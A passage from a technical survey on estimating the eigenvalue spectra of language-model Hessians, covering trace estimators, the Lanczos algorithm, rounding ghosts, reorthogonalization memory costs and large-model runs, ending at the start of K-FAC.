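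The error of the trace estimate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt s$, where $s$ is the number of matrix-vector products, so each further digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many products. For a Hessian, the relative error at a fixed $s$ has no upper bound, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace but not in the variance of the estimate.

### Hutch++ and XTrace

A few large eigenvalues cause most of the scatter, and Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, compute their contribution separately. With a budget of $M$ products, the algorithm works as follows:

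1. Multiply $A$ by $M/3$ random sign vectors. This stretches them most along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the results lean towards those directions.
2. Turn the results into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $Q$.
3. Multiply $A$ by each column $q$ and add up the values $q^\top Aq$. This is the exact trace of the part of $A$ that acts within these directions.
4. Take $M/3$ fresh sign vectors, subtract their components along $Q$, and apply Hutchinson's estimator to what is left.

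With one vector per step, multiplying $(1,1)$ by the hand-worked Hessian gives $(7,4)$. The curvature along $(7,4)$ is $5.85$, within $0.01$ of the largest eigenvalue. Step 4 adds $-0.12$ if the fresh vector is $(1,1)$ and $-1.58$ if it is $(1,-1)$, so the possible estimates are $5.73$ and $4.27$, instead of $11$ and $-1$.

For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, a variant that uses normally distributed vectors in step 1 has a typical relative error of at most $4/(M-2)$. It needs 402 matrix-vector products to guarantee a typical error of 1%, while Hutchinson's estimator needs 20,000 in the worst case. Meyer and colleagues also prove that no method based on matrix-vector products can improve on this $1/M$ rate by more than a logarithmic factor. For a Hessian, the bound is relative to the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, which can be far larger than the trace.

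How much Hutch++ improves on Hutchinson's estimator depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. On matrices with 5,000 rows and eigenvalues $i^{-c}$, Meyer and colleagues found a clear advantage when the decay was fast and essentially none when it was slow, because Hutchinson's estimator already does well there. For 7 billion eigenvalues falling as $1/i$, the published bounds imply an error of about 0.45% for Hutchinson's estimator after 300 matrix-vector products and 0.12% for Hutch++. But Hutch++ would then need 2,800 gigabytes to store $Q$, which would hold about a hundred vectors, each as long as the parameter vector.

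Hutch++ uses each random vector either to find the large directions or to estimate the remainder, while *XTrace* (2023) uses every vector for both. XTrace multiplies $A$ by a set of sign vectors. It then sets each vector aside in turn, builds $Q$ from the products of the others, uses the vector set aside to probe the remainder, and averages the results. Small corrections to a single factorization give each version of $Q$, so the rotation needs no extra products with $A$. In a test by Epperly and colleagues on a 4,096-row matrix from quantum physics, XTrace beat Hutch++ when the eigenvalues fell fast, and all methods were about equal when the eigenvalues fell slowly.

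*Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) adds a version that adjusts the split between the two phases to meet a chosen error tolerance. It also gives a version for matrices without negative eigenvalues that needs only one round of matrix-vector products, all of which can run in parallel.

### From one sum to the whole list

For a function $f$, the matrix $f(A)$ has the same eigenvectors as $A$, with each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ replaced by $f(\lambda_i)$. Its trace is $\sum_i f(\lambda_i)$. If $f$ is one below some threshold and zero above it, the trace is the number of eigenvalues below the threshold. If $f(\lambda)=\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$, the trace is roughly the number of directions with curvature above $\mu$.

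Hutchinson's estimator for such a trace needs

$$v^\top f(A)v=\sum_if(\lambda_i)\,(v^\top u_i)^2,$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvector. The right-hand side depends only on the eigenvalues and their weights $(v^\top u_i)^2$. Call this weighted list the sampled spectrum. For a random probe of length one, the weights average $1/D$ each, as the first section explained, so the sampled spectrum is a randomly reweighted copy of the true one. The Lanczos algorithm condenses its billions of entries into $m$ values with $m$ weights.

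### The Lanczos algorithm, line by line

The algorithm, which dates from 1950, builds perpendicular unit vectors $q_1,q_2,\dots$ one product at a time. Start with $q_1=v/\|v\|$, $q_0=0$ and $\beta_0=0$. Then, for $j=1,\dots,m$:

1. Compute the curvature product $z=Aq_j$.
2. Measure how much of it lies along the current vector: $\alpha_j=q_j^\top z$.
3. Subtract the parts along the last two vectors: $z\leftarrow z-\alpha_jq_j-\beta_{j-1}q_{j-1}$.
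4. Record the length of what remains: $\beta_j=\|z\|$.
5. Rescale it to length one: $q_{j+1}=z/\beta_j$.

Step 3 needs to subtract only two components to make the new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because the other components are already zero. For $i<j-1$, the component of $Aq_j$ along $q_i$ equals $(Aq_i)^\top q_j$, and $Aq_i$ is a combination of $q_1,\dots,q_{i+1}$, which are all perpendicular to $q_j$. Rounding errors gradually destroy the orthogonality of the vectors, so reliable implementations store all of them and subtract every component.

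The recorded numbers form a small matrix with entries only on the diagonal and next to it:

$$T_m=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1&\beta_1&&\\\beta_1&\alpha_2&\ddots&\\&\ddots&\ddots&\beta_{m-1}\\&&\beta_{m-1}&\alpha_m\end{pmatrix}.$$

A laptop can compute the eigenvalues $\vartheta_1,\dots,\vartheta_m$ of the Lanczos tridiagonal matrix, called the Ritz values, in well under a second even for $m=1{,}000$. The weight $\omega_j$ of the Ritz value $\vartheta_j$ is the square of the first entry of its unit eigenvector, because the first basis vector $q_1$ is the probe.

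Stochastic Lanczos quadrature does this for $s$ random probes and averages the $s$ weighted lists, using $sm$ matrix-vector products in total. Multiplying $\sum_j\omega_jf(\vartheta_j)$ by $D$ gives an estimate of the trace of $f(A)$. Ghorbani and colleagues drew a smooth spectral density by replacing each Ritz value with a narrow bell curve whose area equals that value's weight.

### Four eigenvalues by hand

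Take a diagonal matrix with eigenvalues $0$, $1$, $2$ and $9$, and the probe $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, which gives each eigenvalue a weight of $\tfrac14$.

The first product is $\tfrac12(0,1,2,9)$, and its component along the probe is $\alpha_1=12/4=3$. Subtracting three times the probe leaves $\tfrac12(-3,-2,-1,6)$, whose length is $\beta_1=\sqrt{12.5}\approx3.54$. The second vector is therefore $q_2=(-3,-2,-1,6)/\sqrt{50}$, and

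$$\alpha_2=\frac{0\cdot9+1\cdot4+2\cdot1+9\cdot36}{50}=6.6.$$

The matrix $T_2$, with rows $(3,\,3.54)$ and $(3.54,\,6.6)$, has eigenvalues $0.83$ and $8.77$. The lower one represents the group $0$, $1$ and $2$, and the upper one represents the outlier at $9$.

| Steps | Ritz values | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.83, 8.77 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.15, 1.77, 8.999 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.25 |
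| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 9 | 0.25 each |

After three steps the algorithm has found the outlier almost exactly, while the other two Ritz values still blur three eigenvalues together.

### Why $m$ steps match $2m-1$ moments

The $k$-th moment of the sampled spectrum is the weighted average of $\lambda_i^k$, which equals $v^\top A^kv$ for a unit-length probe $v$. In the example, the first three moments are $3$, $21.5$ and $184.5$, and the two Ritz values from step 2 reproduce all three. For the fourth moment they give $1{,}614$ instead of $1{,}644.5$.

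In general, $m$ steps match the first $2m-1$ moments. The vectors $q_1,\dots,q_m$ span the same space as $v,Av,\dots,A^{m-1}v$, and $T_m$ records how $A$ acts between vectors in that space. The moment $v^\top A^{2m-1}v$ is the inner product of $A^{m-1}v$ with $A$ times $A^{m-1}v$. Since $A^{m-1}v$ lies in the space, $T_m$ determines this moment. The next moment involves $A^mv$, which lies outside the space.

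### Guarantees for sums and for the density

Matching moments makes the estimate exact for any polynomial $f$ of degree up to $2m-1$. For other functions, the error for a single unit-length probe is at most twice the largest gap between $f$ and the best such polynomial, over an interval that contains every eigenvalue. Ubaru, Chen and Saad analysed the method systematically in 2017 for functions that are smooth or analytic (given by a power series near each point). For analytic functions, the gap shrinks exponentially with $m$. But the theory assumes exact arithmetic, and variation between probes adds further error. The theory also gives no useful bound for counting eigenvalues below a threshold, since no polynomial can closely approximate a sudden jump.

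Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021), in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, bound the error in the distribution itself. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, counting work as weight times distance moved. Choose a tolerance $t$ and a failure probability $\eta$. If

$$m>\frac{12}{t}+\frac12\qquad\text{and}\qquad s>\frac{4\ln(2D/\eta)}{(D+2)\,t^2},$$

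then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the estimated spectrum lies within $t$ times the width of the true spectrum, from its smallest eigenvalue to its largest. The probes must be uniform on the sphere and the arithmetic exact. The theorem holds for any symmetric matrix, including one with negative eigenvalues.

For 7 billion parameters and a tolerance of 1%, the theorem requires 1,201 steps and a single probe, but it guarantees almost nothing for a language model. If the eigenvalues fall as $1/i$, their mean is about $3.3\times10^{-9}$ of the largest. Guessing, without any measurements, that all 7 billion eigenvalues are zero would therefore give an error of only $3.3\times10^{-9}$ of the width, three million times smaller than the tolerance. The theorem is useful for spectra that spread over their whole range, and Chen and colleagues prove that the number of steps cannot be much smaller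 for such spectra.

They also derive bounds that use the Ritz values and weights from an actual run and can be much tighter. For ResNet20, a small image network, these bounds showed with 99% confidence that roughly 94–99% of the Hessian's eigenvalues lay between $-0.1$ and $0.1$.

### How far down the spectrum is visible

Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that $m$ Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_1/m^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. By this rule, the 1,200 steps they used resolve eigenvalues down to about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest, while 20 steps would resolve them only down to about 400 times smaller.

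The rule is a heuristic, but polynomial approximation explains where the square comes from. The function $1/(\lambda+\mu)$ changes quickly when $\lambda$ is near $\mu$ and slowly elsewhere. Approximating it from zero to $\lambda_1$ takes a polynomial of degree about $\sqrt{\lambda_1/\mu}$. Since Lanczos quadrature with $m$ steps is exact only for polynomials of degree below $2m$, it captures detail at the scale of $\mu$ only if $\mu$ is at least about $\lambda_1/m^2$.

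This argument relies on zero being at the end of the spectrum, which is correct for the Gauss-Newton matrix. A Hessian also has negative eigenvalues, so zero lies inside its spectrum, where polynomials are less flexible than at the ends. Meterez and colleagues saw wider error bands for the Hessian and compare the effect to halving the depth. The loss of resolution could be much greater if the sampled spectrum were symmetric about zero, because 1,200 steps on $A$ would then give the same information as 600 steps on $A^2$. The rule would resolve eigenvalues of $A^2$ down to $\lambda_1^2/600^2$, and so eigenvalues of $A$ only down to $\lambda_1/600$.

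Gauss-Radau quadrature replaces the rule of thumb with error bands for a particular run. Pick any value $\lambda$ that is not already a Ritz value. Add one row and column to $T_m$, with $\beta_m$ next to the diagonal and the new diagonal entry

$$\gamma=\lambda+\beta_m^2\,\big[(T_m-\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{mm},$$

which makes $\lambda$ an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix. Add up the weights of the eigenvalues above $\lambda$ and multiply by $D$. This is a lower limit on the rank of $\lambda$, meaning the number of eigenvalues above it in the sampled spectrum. Including the weight at $\lambda$ itself gives an upper limit.

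In the four-eigenvalue example, take $\lambda=5$ after two steps. The leftover length is $\beta_2\approx1.56$, so $\gamma\approx5.31$, and the enlarged matrix has eigenvalues $0.68$, $5$ and $9.23$ with weights $0.68$, $0.11$ and $0.22$. Multiplying the weight above $5$ by four gives a lower bound of $0.87$ on the rank, and including the weight at $5$ gives an upper bound of $1.29$. The true number of eigenvalues above $5$ is one. Meterez and colleagues repeated this calculation over a grid of $\lambda$ values to draw a band around their whole spectrum.

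The band covers only the error from stopping after $m$ steps, not the randomness of the weights, which were all $\tfrac14$ in the example. Chen and colleagues show that the total weight of any $r$ eigenvalues follows a beta distribution. Its variance implies a typical relative error of about $\sqrt{2/r}$ in the rank, which is 141% at rank one, 14% at rank 100 and 0.14% at rank one million. One probe is therefore enough for the tail, as Meterez and colleagues also found in practice.

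### Finding a single eigenvalue

Each of 7 billion eigenvalues carries one seven-billionth of the weight on average, so doubling the largest would change the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of only about $1.4\times10^{-10}$ of the spectrum's width. No realistic guarantee on the density is tight enough to rule out such a change, so a good density estimate is no evidence that the largest eigenvalue is right. Lanczos does find isolated extreme eigenvalues well, but for a reason separate from the density guarantee.

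The largest Ritz value is the highest curvature in any direction within the span of $v,Av,\dots,A^{m-1}v$. It can never exceed the true largest eigenvalue. Every vector in that span is a polynomial in $A$ applied to the probe. A polynomial that is large at $\lambda_1$ and small at all the other eigenvalues turns the probe almost entirely towards the first eigenvector, even if the two were nearly perpendicular to begin with. The classical convergence bound uses a Chebyshev polynomial $C_{m-1}$, which stays between $-1$ and $1$ on an interval and grows as fast as possible outside it:

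$$\lambda_1-\vartheta_1\le(\lambda_1-\lambda_D)\left(\frac{\tan\phi}{C_{m-1}(1+2g)}\right)^2.$$

Here $\vartheta_1$ is the largest Ritz value, $\phi$ is the angle between the probe and the first eigenvector, and $g$ is the gap $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ divided by the width of the rest of the spectrum, $\lambda_2-\lambda_D$.

The conditions are thus some overlap with the eigenvector, a gap, and exact arithmetic. A random probe provides the overlap. For 7 billion parameters, $\tan\phi$ is typically about 84,000, but the Chebyshev polynomial grows exponentially and soon offsets this. About 8% of probes have a tenth of the typical overlap or less. At a gap of 10%, reducing the overlap tenfold adds about four steps.

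The table applies the bound to 7 billion parameters and an error of 1% of the spectrum's width. It also gives the corresponding numbers for power iteration on a matrix without negative eigenvalues. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by $A$ and rescales the result.

| Gap $g$ | Products with Lanczos | Products with power iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 21 |
| 10% | 25 | 145 |
| 1% | 73 | 1,372 |

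These figures are for the worst case, in which all the other eigenvalues lie just below the gap. In language models most of them lie near zero, so both methods should converge sooner. Without a gap, the largest Ritz value still approaches $\lambda_1$, but the corresponding Ritz vector may mix several eigenvectors. If several eigenvalues are exactly equal, a single run finds that value only once.

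### Other methods

Power iteration uses only the latest vector, so it needs more matrix-vector products than Lanczos but very little memory. It converges to the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, which may be negative, as it was for the Adam-rescaled Hessian at a batch size of 1,024.

The kernel polynomial method estimates a density from moments of Chebyshev polynomials instead of Ritz values. It computes them with the recurrence $w_k=2Aw_{k-1}-w_{k-2}$, which gives two moments per matrix-vector product. The recurrence doesn't depend on inner products between long vectors, which require communication when the vectors are spread over many chips, and it doesn't need the vectors to stay orthogonal. But the user must know in advance an interval containing the whole spectrum. The method also spreads its resolution over that interval in a fixed pattern, whereas Lanczos adapts to gaps and isolated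 eigenvalues. If one outlier is a thousand times larger than nearly everything else, most of the kernel polynomial method's resolution goes to an almost empty range.

Randomized low-rank factorization stops after the third step of Hutch++. It multiplies $A$ by a block of random vectors, builds $Q$, and uses the eigenvalues of the small matrix $Q^\top AQ$ as estimates of the largest eigenvalues of $A$. Epperly and colleagues show that with $2r+1$ random vectors, the expected squared error of the approximation $QQ^\top A$ is at most twice that of the best rank-$r$ approximation. The products within each of the two rounds can run in parallel, while Lanczos must compute its products one at a time. But two rounds only produce low-degree polynomials in $A$, so the estimates of the extreme eigenvalues are usually less accurate than those from Lanczos with the same number of products. The factorization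 suits spectra that decay quickly and tasks that need a compact approximation of the matrix, such as solving linear systems faster.

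## Depth, memory and rounding in spectra of language models

Rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos vectors lose their orthogonality, and correcting this requires keeping all of them in memory. For a language model, memory therefore limits how many steps a run can take. The most careful study so far took 1,200 steps on a model with 168 million parameters, while the runs on models with 70 and 120 billion parameters took ten.

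### How rounding creates ghost eigenvalues

Each Lanczos step orthogonalizes the new vector against only the last two. Rounding leaves small components along the earlier vectors, and nothing in the recurrence removes them. If the span of the earlier vectors already contains a good approximation to an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue, further multiplications by $A$ amplify the leftover component along that eigenvector more than the rest, as in power iteration. The algorithm then finds the same eigenvalue again, producing extra copies known as ghosts.

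The matrix from the previous section with eigenvalues $0$, $1$, $2$ and $9$ gives an extreme case. After four steps the perpendicular vectors span the four-dimensional space, so the remainder should be zero, but in double precision it is typically around $10^{-15}$. Dividing this rounding error by its length gives a fifth unit vector, which cannot be perpendicular to the other four. Four more steps would find roughly the same four eigenvalues again.

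In a large matrix the trouble starts long before the vectors fill the space. Christopher Paige worked out when in the 1970s, and Chen (2026), in *A simple stability analysis of the Lanczos algorithm in finite precision arithmetic*, gives a short proof. Let $x$ be the Ritz vector that belongs to a Ritz value $\vartheta$. Let $\rho$ be the algorithm's estimate of the length of $Ax-\vartheta x$, which is zero for an exact eigenvector. If each operation has relative accuracy $\varepsilon$, then after $m$ steps

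$$|x^\top q_{m+1}|\cdot\rho\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon\,\|A\|,$$

where $\|A\|$ is the largest eigenvalue in magnitude and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a factor that grows polynomially with $m$. While $\rho$ is large, the new vector $q_{m+1}$ has to be almost perpendicular to $x$. Once $\rho$ has shrunk to about $\varepsilon\|A\|$, the bound allows any overlap at all. The vectors therefore lose orthogonality only towards eigenvectors that the algorithm has already found. In Chen's example, a 64-row matrix in single precision, the largest Ritz value became as accurate as rounding allows around step 13, and orthogonality then broke down completely.

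The accuracy $\varepsilon$ also covers the matrix-vector products. Computing them as a difference of two gradients is less accurate than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the breakdown can begin earlier.

### What ghosts spoil

*The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) gives an example of a matrix whose largest eigenvalues are $1000.00$, $588.17$ and $345.97$. The plain recurrence returned $1000.00$ three times and $588.17$ at least twice, so counting Ritz values would give three outliers at $1000.00$ instead of one.

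Counting by weight is safer because the copies share the weight of a single eigenvalue. Chen's analysis explains this by showing that $m$ steps on $A$ in rounded arithmetic give the same output as exact arithmetic would give for a larger matrix, made of $m+1$ copies of $A$ with a perturbation of about $\varepsilon\|A\|$. The perturbation splits each eigenvalue into a tight cluster, and the algorithm can find several eigenvalues in it. Some ghosts get almost no weight. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the average weight per eigenvalue is $7\times10^{-10}$, *HessFormer* reports a probable ghost with a weight of $10^{-27}$.

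Leonid Knizhnerman proved a related result in 1996, showing that the first $2m-1$ Chebyshev moments stay accurate to about machine precision even when the Lanczos vectors are far from orthogonal. On these grounds, *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* calls the widespread reluctance to use the plain recurrence "often unfounded". The theorems explain why the broad shape of a spectrum usually survives rounding, but they guarantee little about a particular run. Chen concedes that the existing bounds are too loose to be informative, even for small problems in double precision.

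Chen and colleagues point out that each ghost uses up a curvature product that could have refined the rest of the spectrum. They found almost no difference between rounded and exact arithmetic for a spectrum without isolated eigenvalues, but the Hessians of language models have isolated eigenvalues. Early *HessFormer* plots showed several values bunched at the top of the spectrum, where theory suggested there should be one. A comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with and without correction, showed that the extra values were ghosts. They had appeared within 25 steps, although the range of the spectrum and the shape of its bulk were still right.

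### What reorthogonalization costs

Full reorthogonalization subtracts a new vector's components along all the earlier ones, and a second pass removes what rounding left behind in the first.

*Revisiting the role of reorthogonalisation in LSQR* (2026), a study of a related algorithm for least-squares problems, calls this prohibitively expensive unless the number of steps is very small compared with the size of the problem. It counts two costs, arithmetic that grows with the square of the number of steps and storage for all the vectors. For language models the arithmetic hardly matters, because the curvature products are so much more expensive. One pass at step $j$ takes about $4Dj$ operations for $D$ parameters, so two passes over $m$ steps take about $4Dm^2$. A gradient takes about $6D$ operations per token. For a run of 1,200 steps on 10 million tokens, the ratio is

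$$\frac{4D\times1{,}200^2}{6D\times10^7}\approx0.1.$$

All the reorthogonalization in the run therefore takes about a tenth as much arithmetic as computing a single gradient, whatever the size of the model, so the remaining constraint is memory.

### Twelve hundred steps on a small model

Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 steps with two-pass reorthogonalization on a model with 150 million parameters, or 168 million with the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. They averaged each product over 10 million tokens, and the stored vectors took up about 750 GB, spread over 16 H100 GPUs. They did two such runs, one starting from a random probe and one from the gradient, for each of four matrices (the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix, each with and without Adam's rescaling) at each of nine checkpoints. In total, they computed 86,400 products over 864 billion tokens, nearly 300 times as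 much text as each model was trained on.

They first tried the plain recurrence, which lost accuracy around depth 100 at every precision they tested. This seems to conflict with Knizhnerman's theorem, under which higher precision should help. One possible explanation is that the error in the curvature products stayed the same, since storing the vectors more precisely does not reduce it.

Using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million left the rescaled Gauss-Newton spectrum almost unchanged, even deep in the tail. This result comes from one small model, but it is better evidence that a modest sample is enough than the earlier test on Pythia-160M, because the deep run could have revealed a change among the small eigenvalues.

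The strongest check ran the algorithm on four spectra that were known in advance. Two followed power laws, and two were copied from the estimates for the rescaled Gauss-Newton matrix and Hessian. The algorithm recovered all four with small relative errors far into the tail. This tests the Lanczos steps, the quadrature and the randomness of a single probe, but it cannot detect errors in the curvature products of a real network.

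### Storing the vectors of a larger model

Storing 1,200 vectors of 168 million entries at four bytes per entry takes 806 billion bytes, or 751 gigabytes of $2^{30}$ bytes each, which matches the reported figure. The table extends this calculation to larger models, using decimal units.

| Parameters | One vector | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 million | 0.67 GB | 6.7 GB | 67 GB | 0.81 TB |
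| 7 billion | 28 GB | 0.28 TB | 2.8 TB | 34 TB |
| 70 billion | 280 GB | 2.8 TB | 28 TB | 336 TB |
| 120 billion | 480 GB | 4.8 TB | 48 TB | 576 TB |

With 80 GB per GPU, the vectors alone would fill 420 GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7,200 for the 120-billion one.

Restarting avoids storing every vector. After a few dozen steps, the program combines its vectors into a few promising Ritz vectors, discards the rest and continues from the ones it kept. This works well for the few largest eigenvalues, but not for a spectral density. The density's weights measure overlaps with the original random probe, and after a restart the algorithm no longer starts from that probe. The small eigenvalues also need one long run without restarts.

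Selective reorthogonalization uses Paige's result that the Lanczos vectors lose orthogonality only towards converged Ritz vectors, so the program can subtract those components alone. The version in *A finite-precision Lanczos-Golub-Welsch route to probability-table construction in resonance self-shielding* (2026), a paper on nuclear-reactor calculations, also monitors the remaining overlap and does a full correction when it grows too large. But a Ritz vector is a combination of all the Lanczos vectors, so the program still has to store or recompute them. The method mainly saves arithmetic in the reorthogonalization, which is already a small part of the computation for a language model.

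Offloading moves the vectors to ordinary memory or disk, an idea that Granziol and Juarev leave for future work. It looks easy for short runs. The server used for *HessFormer* had 7.7 TB of fast disks that could read 12.4 GB a second. Ten vectors for a 70-billion-parameter model would fit, and reading them back for one correction pass per step would take about 21 minutes in total, compared with 30 hours for the ten products. A run of 1,200 steps at 7 billion parameters is harder. One pass per step would mean reading about 20 million gigabytes, which would take about 19 days at that speed, so the work would have to be divided among the disks of many servers.

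### How precisely to store them

Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 would halve the memory, but two studies seem to disagree about whether 16 bits are accurate enough. Granziol and Juarev compared bfloat16 with 32-bit storage on Pythia-160M, using full reorthogonalization and 32-bit arithmetic in both cases. They found that the plotted spectra barely differed, apart from slightly broader outliers at one finite-difference step size, and concluded that bfloat16 is sufficient. Meterez and colleagues found that storing the vectors in fp16, another 16-bit format, reduced accuracy, while 64-bit storage was no better than 32-bit.

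The format does not explain the disagreement. Rounding to fp16 changes a number by at most about 0.05%, against 0.4% for bfloat16, so the format that failed is the more precise one. (This assumes numbers in fp16's normal range. The entries of a unit vector in a model this size lie near its lower end, and in larger models they would need rescaling.)

Depth explains it better. Meterez and colleagues put the depth of the earlier large-model runs at around 10 to 20. By the resolution rule from the previous section, halved for a spectrum with both signs, such runs can't resolve anything smaller than 1% to 4% of the largest eigenvalue, which is coarser than bfloat16's rounding error. A 1,200-step run is meant to resolve eigenvalues around a millionth of the largest. An error of 0.05% is far too big for this, while the 32-bit error of about $6\times10^{-8}$ is small enough that 64 bits add nothing.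 This comparison is only a rough guide, because rounding errors in millions of entries partly cancel, but it fits all the reported results. It also implies that 16-bit storage is safe mainly for short runs, which need the least memory.

### Ten steps at 70 and 120 billion parameters

The table applies the resolution rule to the Hessian runs, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude. Each range gives the resolution for a spectrum with both positive and negative eigenvalues, from $4\lambda_1/m^2$ at best to $2\lambda_1/m$ at worst.

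| Run | Steps | Reorthogonalization | Smallest eigenvalue resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meterez and colleagues, 168 million | 1,200 | full | $\lambda_1/360{,}000$ to $\lambda_1/600$ |
| *HessFormer*, Pythia-12B | 20 | none | $\lambda_1/100$ to $\lambda_1/10$ |
| *HessFormer*, 70 billion | 10 | none | $\lambda_1/25$ to $\lambda_1/5$ |
| Granziol and Juarev, 120 billion | 10 | none | $\lambda_1/25$ to $\lambda_1/5$ |

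The 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own reasoning model. *HessFormer* lists all ten Ritz values for a sample of Wikipedia text. They range from $-82{,}222$ to $21{,}408$, and the one at $0.0145$ has nearly all the weight. The values nearest to it are $-7{,}015$ and $4{,}249$, a gap that fits the rule. Multiplying the Ritz values' weights by 70 billion converts them to eigenvalue counts. If we ignore rounding and the randomness of the single probe, between 8 and 22 eigenvalues lie below $-7{,}015$ and between 2 and 28 lie above $4{,}249$. The Ritz values don't show how the other 70 billion or so are distributed between those two limits, so thousands of them could be in the hundreds.

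The position of that lump means little, because on a sample of news text it was at $0.0000011$ instead of $0.0145$. *HessFormer* leaves open whether the Hessian has truly flat directions or only very many nearly flat ones, and ten steps are too few to tell. The news run also shows signs of ghosts or rounding error, since its three lowest Ritz values have weights between a hundred and five million times smaller than the average weight per eigenvalue.

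*HessFormer* may be too cautious in recommending fewer than 20 steps to avoid wasting computation on ghosts. In its own 25-step test, the spectrum kept the right overall shape, and Meterez and colleagues saw the plain recurrence fail only near depth 100. Even without reorthogonalization, 50 steps would improve the best-case resolution from $\lambda_1/25$ to about $\lambda_1/600$, though at three hours per product they would take more than six days.

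The 120-billion-parameter run used OpenAI's open-weight model and Wikipedia text cut into sequences of 64 tokens, and kept only the vectors that the recurrence needs. Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious artefacts of low precision and take this as a sign that the analysis is correct. But ghosts have little time to form in ten steps, and their absence doesn't show whether other sources of error, such as the very small finite-difference step, affected the result. The theorem they cite in support assumes that the errors in successive products are independent and average to zero, but the truncation error of a finite difference is systematic. Because the sequences were short, the result describes the curvature of the model's loss only when it predicts text from at most 63 earlier tokens.

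The rule also applies to claims about the share of eigenvalues near zero. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a one-billion-parameter Llama model during training for low-precision weights. It counted estimated eigenvalues between $-0.001$ and $0.001$ as zero, and found that their share rose from 7% to 41% over 80,000 steps of training with 3-bit weights. The largest eigenvalue at the end was about $6$, which is 6,000 times the threshold. Resolving the threshold takes at least 155 Lanczos steps, and possibly thousands, on a spectrum with positive and negative eigenvalues. In a shallower run, the estimated share depends on where a few heavily weighted Ritz values happen to fall. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the same threshold would put almost no eigenvalues at zero for the Wikipedia text and almost all of them for the news text.

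### Large negative eigenvalues

Both large runs found large negative eigenvalues. On the Wikipedia text, the most negative Ritz value of the 70-billion model was almost four times the magnitude of the most positive. Shallow depth doesn't undermine this finding, because Ritz values cannot lie outside the true range of the spectrum in exact arithmetic, and Paige showed that with rounding they can lie only slightly outside it. *HessFormer* used exact products, so the Hessian on that sample almost certainly has an eigenvalue near $-82{,}000$ or below. The evidence is weaker for the 120-billion model, because the finite-difference products may be wrong.

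The full training data might not give the same result, since the negative eigenvalues of Pythia-12B vanished on a larger sample. The 70-billion-parameter model's negative eigenvalues persisted on larger samples, but a limited computing budget restricted these tests.

*HessFormer* calls the result strange for a trained model, since moving along such a direction should greatly reduce the loss. Granziol and Juarev take it as a sign that the model has not memorized the text, and suggest that this may be relevant to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. They call the plot "only indicative" because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on and lacked the resources to repeat the run with other sample sizes.

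This reading is partly right. The Hessian of a model that fits every token perfectly has no negative eigenvalues, so a clearly negative one rules out perfect memorization of the sample. But that is a weak conclusion, and the loss itself gives it with a tiny fraction of the computation. A negative eigenvalue doesn't distinguish text the model has never seen from text it has partly learned, and no evidence supports the further inference to hallucination.

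A large negative eigenvalue also does not show that the loss could fall far. With a curvature of $-82{,}222$ and no slope, moving a distance $t$ lowers the loss by about $41{,}111\,t^2$. Cross-entropy cannot go below zero, so if the loss starts at $2$, the downward curve must flatten out before $t=0.007$. This distance is tiny compared with the length of the whole vector of 70 billion weights, which is about 5,000 if a typical weight is $0.02$. The eigenvalue cannot be used to predict how much the loss falls before the curve flattens. A direct test could move the model a short way along the Ritz vector and measure the loss on fresh text, which requires storing only the ten Lanczos vectors.

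## Approximating curvature layer by layer

The Lanczos algorithm assumes only that the curvature matrix is symmetric, but only a few steps are practical for a large model. Most applied work instead assumes that the matrix has a simple structure and fits that structure to data. The usual choice is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates the Fisher matrix. For cross-entropy loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to speed up training.

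### Two assumptions

K-FAC assumes that layers do not interact, so it sets to zero every entry of the Fisher matrix that links weights in two different weight matrices. The resulting approximation is block-diagonal, with one block for each weight matrix.

Martens and Grosse argued that the inverse of the Fisher matrix is roughly block-diagonal, but they did not defend this assumption for the matrix itself. In their experiments on small networks, the inverse was roughly block-diagonal and the Fisher matrix was not. This is possible because many small off-diagonal entries in the inverse can have a large combined effect. For example, if 100 quantities each have variance one and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix are only 1% as large as the diagonal ones. But setting them to zero makes the inverse 100 times too large along the direction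 in which all the quantities move together.

The other assumption concerns a single weight matrix $W$, which turns an input $h$ into $Wh$. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $Wh$, which the backward pass computes anyway. The gradient for the weights is the outer product $\delta h^\top$. Stacking its columns gives the vector $h\otimes\delta$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the left factor by that entry times the whole right factor. The Fisher block is therefore

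$$F_W=\mathbb{E}\big[(h\otimes\delta)(h\otimes\delta)^\top\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[hh^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]=A\otimes B.$$

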